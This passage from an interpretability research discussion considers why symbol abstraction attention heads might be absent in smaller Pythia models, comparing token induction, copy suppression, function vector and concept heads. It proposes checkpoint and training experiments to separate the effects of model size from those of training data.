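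The timing results are similarly limited, because they are little evidence about models that never form a head, even if every model that does form it does so at the same point in training. In the Pythia models, copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of repeating a word, also varied in strength even though they emerged at similar token counts.

Token induction is also unusually easy to learn from text. Almost any long document repeats names and phrases, and copying helps a model predict each repetition. Representing a word's abstract role helps only when a pattern recurs with different words and the model has no simpler way to predict the next one. A small model may therefore learn to copy as early as a large one but not learn symbol abstraction, because using its limited parameters for other things improves its predictions more.

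Function vector heads form much later in training than token induction heads and score very low in Pythia-70M, so they already differ somewhat from the pattern of simpler heads. Concept heads are poorly separated in Pythia-6.9b, which also hints that training matters at a fixed model size. No published study appears to have measured when symbol abstraction heads form in any pretrained model.

The Pythia checkpoints could help test whether size is the limit. If symbol abstraction heads appeared in the larger Pythia models but were still absent from the smaller ones after 300 billion tokens, size would be a constraint for that text and amount of training. If none of the models had them, the more likely cause would be the family's training text, design or length of training. Training a model of GPT-2 Small's design on Gemma-2's text, with and without a larger model's predictions as targets,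 would then test whether better data are enough for the heads to form at that size.
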